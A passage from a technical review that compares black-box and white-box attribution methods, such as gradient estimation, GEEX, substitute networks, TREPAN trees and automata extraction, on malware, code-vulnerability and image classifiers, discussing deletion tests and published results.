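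On the toy PDF detector, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, adding 0.01 to the script or the action on opening at (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1.5, while adding it to the fonts raises the output to 1.505. The estimate is therefore (0, 0, 0.5), which equals the true gradient. It has the same saturation problem and gives no credit to the script or the action. A bigger step doesn't help either. A step of −1 removes the feature, so the finite difference becomes single-feature occlusion, which gives the same three scores.

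*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies finite differences to boosted trees that detect malicious circuits. With five features, an explanation takes five extra evaluations and 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP. But the output of boosted trees is a step function, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A feature gets a nonzero score only if the change made to it crosses one of the trees' thresholds, and the scores depend heavily on the size of that change.

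### Changing all the features at once

Another estimator draws N random directions u_1, …, u_N from a normal distribution and computes

g = (1/N)·Σ_k [(f(x + σ·u_k) − f(x))/σ]·u_k.

Suppose the first direction on the toy detector is (1, −0.5, 0.8). Near (1, 1, 1) only the fonts affect the output, so moving along this direction raises it by 0.4σ. The direction contributes 0.4 × (1, −0.5, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.2, 0.32) to the estimate, which gives the script credit only because it changed in the same direction as the fonts. These errors cancel over many directions, and the average approaches (0, 0, 0.5).

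The user can stop after any number of queries, even with thousands of features. But Berahas and colleagues show that matching the accuracy of finite differences requires a number of directions that grows at least in proportion to d and can be much larger than d in practice. For a linear model, finite differences recover the gradient exactly, whereas the mean squared error of the random estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. With 135 features and 136 directions, the typical error is as large as the gradient.

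Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, use a closely related formula, the likelihood-ratio method. They add Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to n copies of the input and compute

g = (1/(n·σ²))·Σ_k f(x + z_k)·z_k.

The derivation replaces the network's gradient, which the user can't compute, with the gradient of the noise's log-density, which is known because the user chose the noise. The expected value of the result is the network's true gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad computes this same average, and the regression by Agarwal and colleagues estimates it.

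This formula is noisier than it needs to be because it doesn't subtract f(x). On the toy detector, with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 copies, each score has a random error of about 0.47, nearly as large as the fonts' slope of 0.5. Subtracting f(x), which is 1.5 here, from every output takes one extra query and reduces the error in the script's score to about 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the method recovers the gradients of image networks with about 150,000 input values. They compared the estimated and true gradients by cosine similarity, which is 100 per cent when the two point in the same direction and zero when they are unrelated. The similarity was 11.4 per cent with 10,000 copies and 20.5 per cent with 100,000. Even for a linear model with as many inputs, 10,000 random directions would give only about 25 per cent.

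To reduce the noise, they perturbed one random rectangle of the picture at a time. With rectangles a tenth of the picture's size, the similarity rose to 38.5 per cent. Their proof that this reduces the variance assumes that each pixel is perturbed equally often with and without rectangles. If each rectangle covers a tenth of the pixels, meeting this assumption takes ten times as many queries.

The estimates still did well when Zhang and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores. On the image network ResNet-18, integrated gradients had a deletion score (lower is better) of 11.9 with true gradients and 10.3 with estimated ones, while RISE scored 13.3. Zhang and colleagues think the noise improves the explanation by smoothing it. A good deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the model's gradients.

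### GEEX

An accurate estimate of the gradient still fails where the function is flat. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, address this with GEEX, which estimates gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input, as integrated gradients does with true ones. Each query uses a random position α on the line and random noise ε:

r_i = (x_i − x′_i)·(1/n)·Σ_k f(x′ + α_k·(x − x′) + ε_k)·ε_{k,i}/σ².

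GEEX uses a new point on the line for every noise sample. A simpler version would pick a few points and estimate the gradient at each from many noisy copies, but the user would then have to decide how to split the queries between points and copies. Cai and Wunder also draw the noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which cancels the constant part of the output without an extra query.

On the toy detector, the estimated slope for the script is close to 1 at the start of the line and close to 0 at the end. Its average along the line is exactly 0.5 because the noise blurs the drop symmetrically around the midpoint. All three features score 0.5, as they do with integrated gradients.

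Cai and Wunder state that with enough queries the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In general, this holds only when the noise is small, because the method integrates the slopes of a blurred version of f. One example is a function of a single feature, f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is zero at both points and everywhere between them, so the score should be 0. With a noise level of 1, it is about 0.32 however many queries the user makes, because some noisy copies have values above 1. Cai and Wunder used this noise level for their two datasets of small greyscale images.

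The evaluation of GEEX removed pixels in order of score and averaged the relative drop in the model's confidence, so higher values are better. Every black-box method had 5,000 queries per explanation.

| Network (what replaced removed pixels) | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | RISE | LIME | Estimated gradient alone | GEEX | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN for digits (baseline) | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.309 |
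| CNN for clothing (baseline) | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.935 | 0.357 |
| Inception V3, photographs (baseline) | 0.378 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 0.795 | 0.400 |
| Inception V3, photographs (random values) | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.729 | 0.906 | 0.743 |

The first two columns are white-box methods. In the rows that use the baseline, the estimated gradient alone scores almost the same as SmoothGrad, as expected if both approximate the same quantity. In those rows, both do slightly worse than random order on photographs, which Cai and Wunder attribute to saturation. Adding the path from the baseline makes the biggest difference.

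GEEX does slightly better than integrated gradients on the small pictures but worse on photographs. The small pictures have 784 pixels, so 5,000 queries allow about six per pixel. A photograph for Inception V3 has 268,203 values, or more than 50 per query. The gap on photographs narrowed as Cai and Wunder increased the number of queries.

All of these are image CNNs, so the comparison doesn't show how GEEX performs on MLPs or recurrent networks. For photographs, Cai and Wunder also smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This makes no sense for the properties of a PDF file, which have no order. But with only 135 features, a user could compute finite differences at 20 points on the line, which takes 2,720 queries and has no sampling error.

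Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, warn that finite differences may take a lot of computation. Their method saves queries without estimating gradients. It hides one square of a picture at a time and fits a statistical model to the resulting changes in the output. This model predicts the effect of hiding other squares and helps choose the position and size of the next one. About 200 queries per picture were typically enough. The saving depends on neighbouring squares having similar effects, so it too would disappear with a table of unordered properties.

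### Words and labels have no small steps

These estimates require inputs that can change by small amounts. The smallest possible change to a PDF file is to add or remove something, such as a script. A file can't contain 1.01 scripts, so a service that takes whole files never receives the feature values that a finite difference or GEEX needs.

Text has the same problem. A white-box method can compute gradients with respect to the numbers in a word's vector, but a customer can only delete the word or replace it with another. *SMA* (2025) describes a "zero-gradient" method that sends randomly altered texts to the model, scores the answers and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per token. Despite its name, this method is closer to LIME than to gradient estimation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses a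 surrogate, because commercial interfaces provide neither gradients nor attention weights.

Gradients are even harder to estimate from labels, because small changes to the input rarely change the label. With the toy detector's threshold of 0.75, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to lower the score at (1, 1, 1) by 0.75 to change the label, a fluctuation of more than ten standard deviations. A user would see the same label thousands of times and learn nothing about the slopes. Larger noise sometimes changes the label, but the estimate then describes a much wider neighbourhood of the input.

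Zhang and colleagues suggest turning labels into numbers. For an image classifier, they use the distance between the predicted and the true category in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For a picture of a dog, "cat" is then a smaller error than "lorry". With only two labels, such as malicious and harmless, the distance can take only two values, so the problem remains.

For free text, the method compares the model's answer with a reference answer, using the vectors that a second, open model assigns to the two texts. In one test, GPT-Vision, a commercial model that answers questions about pictures, wrongly identified one of two cars as the slower, and the map highlighted that car. The map depends partly on how the second model measures similarity between texts, so it doesn't reflect GPT-Vision alone.

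### Training a substitute network

The user can collect many of the model's outputs and train a substitute on them instead of estimating gradients at one point. The user has access to the substitute's weights and gradients, so any white-box method that suits its architecture will run on it without further queries to the original.

Warnecke and colleagues tested this on Mimicus+ and on Drebin+, an Android malware detector with hidden layers of the same size. For each, they trained three substitute networks, with one, two and three layers of 200 units, on the original's predictions. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation to every network and compared the ten highest-scoring features.

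The substitutes shared about 70 per cent of their top ten features with the original on Android malware and about 55 per cent on PDF malware. Two random selections of ten from the 135 PDF features would share about 7 per cent. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the substitutes' explanations agreed better with the original's white-box explanations than black-box methods did, and recommended substitutes as a good alternative. They assumed that the user can make unlimited queries, and they had the originals to compare with.

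A real customer has no original to compare a substitute with, so they might train several substitutes and see whether they agree. This check is unreliable because networks trained on the same answers can share the same errors. On Android malware, the substitutes' top features overlapped by about 85 per cent with one another but only 70 per cent with the original.

Two networks can make similar predictions for different reasons, because features in real data are often correlated. Mimicus+ has two features that count JavaScript elements. One is present in 88 per cent of malicious files and 6 per cent of harmless ones, the other in 83 and 5 per cent. If the original network relies on one and the substitute on the other, they will agree on most files but give different explanations.

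Suppose that, in the toy detector example, a script and an action on opening always occur together in the user's files. The substitute g(x) = x1 + 0.5·x3 then matches the original on every file, but integrated gradients scores the three features at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the original and at 1, 0 and 0.5 for the substitute. One query with a file that has an action but no script would reveal the difference, since the original returns 1 and the substitute returns 0. The user should therefore train the substitute on files with unusual combinations of features as well as ordinary ones.

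A substitute can give the same output as the hidden network on every possible input and still have different gradients. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the functions x1 and x1² have the same output, but their slopes at x1 = 1 are 1 and 2, so gradient × input gives the feature twice the score for x1². Mimicus+ uses only features of this kind, so even a substitute that matched it on every possible file could have this problem.

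Engineers also use substitutes routinely because a physical simulation can be too slow to run thousands of times. They train a fast model on a limited number of runs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes computing integrated gradients from this model's own gradients. It stresses that the scores account for the whole prediction, but that prediction is the fast model's. If the simulation behaves differently, the scores can add up correctly and still be wrong about the simulation.

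A user can catch some of these errors by testing the substitute's explanation on the original network. Removing the ten highest-scored features one at a time takes ten more queries. If the original's output barely changes, the explanation describes only the substitute.

### Decision trees from an MLP

The substitute can be a decision tree instead of another network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described TREPAN in the 1990s, a method that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) classes such methods as "pedagogical", as opposed to "decompositional" methods, which use a network's internal parts. TREPAN's tree explains the model as a whole, and a person can also trace any single prediction through it.

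It works as follows:

1. Label all the training examples with the network's predictions, not the true answers.
2. Pick the node of the tree where a further split could help most. Its priority is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples for that node. If too few training examples reach it, generate more that satisfy all the conditions on the way down, and query the network for their labels.
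4. Find the best split on a single feature, then try to improve it by adding conditions to form an "m-of-n" rule, which requires at least m of n conditions to hold.
5. Turn a new node into a leaf if almost all its examples have the same label. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the tree reaches its size limit.

Step 3 is TREPAN's main advantage over an ordinary decision tree, which runs out of training data in its lower branches. TREPAN can describe the toy detector with a threshold of 0.75 in a single node, using the rule "malicious if at least one of {script, action on opening} is present". This rule makes the "or" explicit, unlike a list of scores.

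Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the training data. Their trees had at most 15 internal nodes.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
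| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the tree matches the true class more often than it matches the network's prediction. Because there are only two classes, the three percentages imply that the tree repeats about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes, compared with more than 80 per cent on the voting data. The tree would often be unable to explain why the network misclassified a DNA sequence, because the tree classifies that sequence correctly.

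The networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. TREPAN also draws each feature of a generated example independently, subject to the conditions on the path, so some examples combine values that never occur together in real data.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) introduces a successor, TREPAC, with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with high probability the tree disagrees with the model on at most a small share of inputs. The theory determines how much training data and how many nodes the tree needs. The case study extracts trees from BERT-based language models to look for gender bias. The guarantee covers inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries, so an auditor could still miss a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

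### Finite automata from a recurrent network

For sequences, the readable substitute can be a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata from recurrent networks with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

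L\* needs answers to membership queries, which test whether the network accepts a particular word, and equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed automaton accepts the same words as the network. If the two differ, the answer must include a counterexample, a word that only one of them accepts.

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row. L\* first queries the empty word, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the simplest automaton has one state and accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 00. L\* then adds a test to its table, namely what happens if another 0 follows:

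| Word so far | Accepted? | Accepted if another 0 follows? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 00 | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 01 | yes | yes |
| 000 | no | no |
| 001 | no | no |

There are three patterns of answers, so the new automaton has three states: "the last symbol wasn't 0", "the last symbol was 0" and "there have been two 0s in a row". A 1 leads from the second state back to the first, because 01 has the same pattern as the empty word. No symbol leads out of the third state. This automaton is correct. Filling in the table took 11 different words.

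Membership queries need only the network's outputs, but Weiss and colleagues use its hidden states for the equivalence query. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and follow the regions and the proposed automaton side by side on longer and longer words. If the network and the automaton classify a word differently, that word is a counterexample.

A conflict also arises if two words lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. In that case, some continuation makes the automaton accept one word and reject the other. Weiss and colleagues run the network on both words with this continuation added. If the automaton misclassifies either extended word, they have a counterexample. If it classifies both correctly, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so they split the region.

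The network itself confirms every counterexample, so none are false. But failing to find one doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

With query access alone, one can replace this step with a search through random words. Weiss and colleagues compared the two methods on a GRU and an LSTM trained to recognise balanced brackets among the letters a to z. With access to the hidden states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training words and handled brackets nested eight deep. With random words, agreement fell to 87.12 per cent for the GRU and 94.19 per cent for the LSTM, and the automata handled brackets nested only two and three deep, respectively. Random search fails because balanced words are rare. For example, the chance that a random word of six symbols is ((())) is about one in 480 million.

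The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it correctly classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The search through hidden states found within seconds that the LSTM also accepted 25.net and 2hs.net, which contain no @ sign. Random search found no such errors in 400 seconds. The extraction failed, however, because the last automaton had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training data.

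Automata suit networks with simple rules and small alphabets. L\* queries the effect of every possible next symbol for each state it finds, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words would require at least 50,000 queries per state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large or infinite alphabets. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs instead of choosing its own queries, so an auditor who has only logs could use this kind of method.

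Other researchers replace the finite automaton with a model that can count. A finite automaton can match brackets only up to a fixed depth, since it needs more states for each level. In *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) learn grammars for nested structures from labelled examples, with short strings of brackets as their running example. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) applies tree automata, which process nested structures directly, to networks that accept or reject strings.

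## How do black-box explanations score against white-box ones?

Warnecke and colleagues ran three white-box and three black-box methods on the same four security systems, which makes their study the most direct test of Guo and colleagues' claim. Two are MLPs: Drebin+ for Android malware and Mimicus+ for PDF files. The third system, DAMD, is a CNN that processes the bytecode of Android apps. The fourth, VulDeePecker, uses a recurrent network with 300 LSTM cells to find vulnerabilities in 50-token snippets of C and C++ code. Each system classified more than 90 per cent of its test samples correctly.

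Warnecke and colleagues used 500 perturbed copies of the input for each LIME or LEMNA explanation. They don't state the number for SHAP, which they ran with Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP software.

### Removing the top features

The main comparison is a deletion test. For each sample, Warnecke and colleagues removed the k features with the highest scores and recorded the network's new score for the class c that it had originally predicted:

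DA_k = f(x without its top k features)_c.

DA_k falls quickly as k grows if an explanation has found the features the network depends on. For the MLPs, removed features were set to zero. Removed bytecode instructions were replaced with an instruction that does nothing, and removed source code tokens were replaced with a vector of zeros. The table gives the area under the DA_k curve, so lower is better.

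| Method | Access | Drebin+ (MLP) | Mimicus+ (MLP) | DAMD (CNN) | VulDeePecker (RNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | White-box | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
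| SHAP | Black-box | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

On both MLPs, all three white-box methods, including the plain gradient, scored better than all three black-box methods. The claim that gradients work poorly on MLPs is therefore wrong for these two networks.

The claim is partly right for the recurrent network. The plain gradient scores badly, beating only SHAP. But integrated gradients scores about as well as LIME, the best black-box method, and relevance propagation scores better than LEMNA, which Guo and colleagues designed with recurrent networks in mind.

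The plain gradient also does badly on the CNN, the design that gradients ought to suit. Areas for different systems aren't directly comparable, so we compare the plain gradient with the best method in each column. It trails by 0.36 on the CNN, 0.29 on the recurrent network and at most 0.03 on the MLPs.

The plain gradient and relevance propagation have almost the same areas on the MLPs. This is expected, because the epsilon rule matches gradient × input on ReLU networks, and gradient × input equals the gradient when a feature's value is 1.

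Two methods can also give different explanations despite having the same area. For example, one code snippet copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated gradients highlights wmemset, the call that fills the source buffer, while LIME highlights memmove, the call that does the copying, and counts wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. VulDeePecker replaces the numbers in the code with placeholders, so the network can't compare 50 with 100 and may have flagged the snippet for a reason other than the overflow. LIME's explanation may therefore not reflect the network's reason, though it looks better to a programmer because the overflow happens in the copying.

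White-box explanations were also shorter. For one malicious app, relevance propagation scored 14 bytecode instructions above a fifth of the maximum, while LEMNA scored 2,048 that high. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or relevance propagation to anyone with access to the network, and LIME or a substitute network to everyone else.

### Different answers on different runs

Warnecke and colleagues also ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how many of the top ten features two runs shared. On the two MLPs and the recurrent network, the overlap was 45 to 48 per cent for LIME, 30 to 42 per cent for LEMNA and 26 to 44 per cent for SHAP. On DAMD, where they compared the top 50, no black-box method exceeded 4 per cent. The white-box methods always scored 100 per cent.

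The black-box explanations vary between runs because the methods perturb the input at random, and 500 perturbations are too few for so many features. The largest app in the DAMD data has more than half a million instructions, so the regression has about a thousand unknown coefficients per perturbation, and the 50 features it ranks highest are mostly sampling noise. Even Mimicus+, with only 135 features, has fewer than four perturbations per feature.

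More queries would make the scores more precise, though the top ten features could still change if the tenth and eleventh have nearly equal scores. Black-box methods don't have to be random. Single-feature occlusion, which Warnecke and colleagues didn't test, gives the same scores every time if the model is deterministic. It would have taken 136 queries on Mimicus+ and 51 on VulDeePecker.

A method can also easily get a perfect overlap without being accurate. Ranking features alphabetically would produce one, and so would running LIME with the same random seed each time.

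### Run time

The table gives the average number of seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0081 | 0.0000078 | 0.011 | 0.00076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.000054 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.0084 | 0.0000017 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| LEMNA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 690 | 6.1 |
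| SHAP | 9.1 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The plain gradient and relevance propagation need only one backward pass and can process many samples at once. All the PDF files fit into a single batch, which is why relevance propagation is about 16,000 times as fast as LIME on Mimicus+. LEMNA is slow because it has to solve a constrained regression, and its run time grows with the number of features. LEMNA took about an hour for the largest app.

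The times for the black-box methods leave out the time spent querying the model. On VulDeePecker, for example, LIME appears 13 times as fast as integrated gradients, but if a query takes as long as computing a plain gradient, 500 queries add 0.38 seconds and the two methods are about equally fast.

An analyst explaining a single file would hardly notice most of these differences. But for 5,000 malicious PDF files, LEMNA would take more than three and a half hours, not counting the queries, while integrated gradients would take about a quarter of a second.

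### Empty explanations for harmless apps

For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, while the plain gradient highlighted the app's use of the touchscreen, its place in the launcher menu and its permission to use the internet.

Warnecke and colleagues trace the zeros to the perturbations. A few features make an app malicious, so removing features at random often makes a malicious app look harmless but hardly ever makes a harmless app look malicious. If all 500 copies get the same label, the regression has no differences to fit and returns zeros.

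They found that a usable explanation might be possible when as few as 5 per cent of the copies changed class. Only 31 per cent of the harmless apps in the Drebin+ data reached that level, compared with 97 per cent of the malicious ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives 24 and 33 per cent for the harmless apps, so the exact figure is uncertain.) The problem was much smaller for PDF files and source code, where 74 and 91 per cent of the negative samples, respectively, reached that level.

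The problem is worse when the user sees only labels, not raw scores. Suppose the toy PDF detector, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, receives a file with odd fonts (x3) but no script (x1) and no action on opening (x2). Removing the fonts lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, so a user who sees the raw score learns that the fonts contributed 0.5. But both scores are below the threshold of 0.75, so the label stays "harmless" and a user who sees only labels gets an empty explanation.

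Another remedy is to fill in the removed features with values from malicious apps instead of zeros. Some of the copies would then gain suspicious features and change class. The explanation would describe how the harmless app differs from malicious ones, which is probably what an analyst wants to know.

Gradient × input and relevance propagation can produce empty explanations, although Warnecke and colleagues write that several white-box methods avoid them by definition. If a file has a script and an action on opening but normal fonts, the toy detector gives it a score of 1. Gradient × input and relevance propagation give all three features a score of zero, because the hidden unit is saturated and the fonts' value is zero. Integrated gradients gives the script and the action 0.5 each.

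### Query-based methods do better on photographs

In studies of image classifiers, some black-box methods have scored better than white-box ones. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds on 1,280 photographs. Their faithfulness score is the insertion-test score minus the deletion-test score, so higher is better. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the highest-scored pixels first. The table shows results for ResNet50, a CNN.

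| Method | Access | Empty pixels are zero | Zero, with filtered gradients | Empty pixels are noise | Seconds per 100 pictures, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 46.6 |
| SquareGrad | White-box | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 42.1 |
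| Occlusion | Black-box | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | 368 |
| HSIC | Black-box | 0.33 | – | 0.36 | 456 |
| Sobol | Black-box | 0.34 | – | 0.33 | 578 |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | 626 |

HSIC and Sobol hide random parts of the picture, as RISE does, and measure how strongly the output depends on each part. SquareGrad averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

The black-box method RISE has the highest score when empty pixels are set to zero. Muzellec and colleagues' results are mixed overall, although they write that black-box methods generally outperform white-box ones. White-box SquareGrad beats the black-box methods HSIC and Sobol without any filtering, and black-box occlusion does worse than white-box integrated gradients.

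They attribute the weakness of many gradient methods largely to max-pooling, whose backward pass leaves a checkerboard pattern in the heatmap. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduces the pattern. The pattern also appears in an untrained network, so it comes from the network's design rather than from what it has learned.

Their remedy, FORGrad, uses a Fourier transform to split the gradient into coarse and fine patterns, deletes everything finer than a cut-off and transforms the rest back. They chose the cut-off for each network and method by maximising the faithfulness score on a separate set of photographs. Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score the most, from 0.23 to 0.37, but RISE still scored higher. On a vision Transformer, filtered integrated gradients came first with 0.21, just ahead of HSIC with 0.20. On ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, filtering lowered the score of integrated gradients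 from 0.11 to 0.07.

These results don't apply to MLPs. An MLP has no pooling layers to create a checkerboard pattern, and the properties of a PDF file have no spatial order, so there are no fine patterns to filter out. If anything, max-pooling is a reason to expect gradients to work worse on CNNs than on MLPs. DAMD also uses max-pooling, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so badly there. It can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients uses the same network's gradients and did best.

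Images are also easier for query-based methods to explain. RISE has about 80 queries per cell with the 7 by 7 grid and 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for one network. LIME had fewer than four per feature on Mimicus+ and about ten per token on VulDeePecker, the only system where it matched the best white-box method. The four systems differ in other ways too, so this pattern doesn't prove that the number of queries made the difference. Running LIME with 5,000 copies would have been a good test.

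Other image studies disagree about the order. In Cai and Wunder's comparison, integrated gradients did better than RISE on photographs.

### What deletion tests reward

Changing the replacement from zeros to random noise lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.24 to 0.06, while occlusion stayed at 0.20. An analyst would therefore prefer integrated gradients when testing with zeros and occlusion when testing with noise, even though the explanations compared are nominally the same.

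This is partly because integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros follows the model's score from an empty picture to the full one, and a test that replaces pixels with zeros measures nearly the same change. But SquareGrad has no such baseline and its test score also fell by half, so a shared baseline doesn't fully explain the drop. For time series, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) also reports that scores depend heavily on whether values are replaced with zeros, Gaussian noise or inverse values.

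Warnecke and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero or close to it, which probably helped integrated gradients. However, their versions of LIME and SHAP also set features to zero when making perturbed copies, so the shared baseline can't easily explain why the white-box methods beat the black-box ones on the MLPs. The plain gradient also did well there, and it doesn't use a baseline.

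Deletion tests also use only the order of the features. The toy detector shows how this can reward a bad explanation. For a file with all three features, removing them one at a time gives these scores:

| Order of removal | Score after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fonts, script, action | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Script, action, fonts | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67 |
| Script, fonts, action | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

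The plain gradient ranks the fonts first and always averages 0.67, the best possible result. Integrated gradients gives all three features the same score. If we break the tie at random, its average is 0.72, because the fonts sometimes come second. So the plain gradient scores better on the test, even though it assigns no importance to the script or the action on opening.

Removing features also produces unnatural inputs, which can confuse a network regardless of which features are removed first. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with two kinds of random heatmap. One had a single smooth blob in a random place, and the other had the same pixel values scattered over the picture. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the scattered maps scored 0.138, almost as good as the plain gradient's 0.127, while the blobs scored 0.205. Only the insertion test clearly separated the plain gradient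 (0.316) from the scattered maps (0.179).

Warnecke and colleagues used neither an insertion test nor a random ranking, so we don't know how much of the drop on each system came from good explanations and how much would have happened anyway. This matters most for small differences. The gap between 0.206 and 0.213 on Mimicus+ means little, but the test is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.499 and 0.919 on DAMD.

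A different measure can reverse a ranking. Muzellec and colleagues also removed random sets of pixels and measured how well the drop in the network's score correlated with the heatmap's values for those pixels. RISE, which had the best faithfulness score on ResNet50, had the lowest correlation of all the methods, 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the scattered random maps.

### Recurrent networks and tables in other studies

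Bhusal and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on an LSTM that finds anomalies in computer logs, an MLP that detects malicious PDF files, and image CNNs. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the drop in probability when they changed that feature. They reported averages instead of separate numbers for each network.

Integrated gradients scored highest (0.777), followed by occlusion (0.676), gradient × input (0.668), DeepLIFT (0.667), LIME (0.217), SHAP (0.171) and the plain gradient (0.105). On this measure, occlusion beat two of the gradient-based methods and the plain gradient came last, which contradicts Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed perturbation methods. As with the film reviews, though, the test resembles occlusion and so favours it.

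They also showed explanations to security experts. The malware expert said they would use only methods that ranked the positions of images in the PDF file first, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Only LIME and the plain gradient put the two main counts of JavaScript elements among their top ten features, although JavaScript is far more common in malicious files. An expert's approval is weak evidence of fidelity, because a network may rely on features that no expert would choose.

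In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) applied Warnecke and colleagues' criteria to neural networks that detect intrusions from tables of network traffic. They tested integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT on three datasets and compared them with LIME and SHAP. They report that the white-box methods scored high on robustness and completeness.

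The completeness result follows partly from their definition, since they treat white-box methods as inherently complete because these methods have access to the model. Their accuracy test, as they describe it, also differs from a deletion test because it leaves out the top features during training as well as testing. A network trained without a feature can learn to use others instead, so the test measures how useful the feature is for detecting intrusions more than how much the original network relied on it.

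For sequences, *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) found integrated gradients among the most reliably faithful methods, but this result was for Transformers.

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients, a white-box method, with occlusion, a black-box one. They used LSTMs that read 30 cycles of sensor data from a simulated jet engine and predict how many more cycles it will last. When they zeroed the fifth of the readings that each method ranked highest, the prediction changed by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients and by 35.3 with occlusion. On two harder datasets, in which the engines run under six different conditions, occlusion did clearly better. The prediction changed by 61 cycles with occlusion and 42 with integrated gradients on one dataset, and by 52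 and 35 on the other.

Zero is a fairly natural replacement here because Nguyen and colleagues scaled each sensor's readings to a mean of zero. The study is small, with 40 engines in the first comparison and 20 for each of the harder datasets, and it has no random ranking either. They also left out KernelSHAP because it takes so much computation. Still, occlusion needs only queries, and on these LSTMs it did at least as well as the white-box method that came first on average in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests.

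## What can no amount of querying establish?

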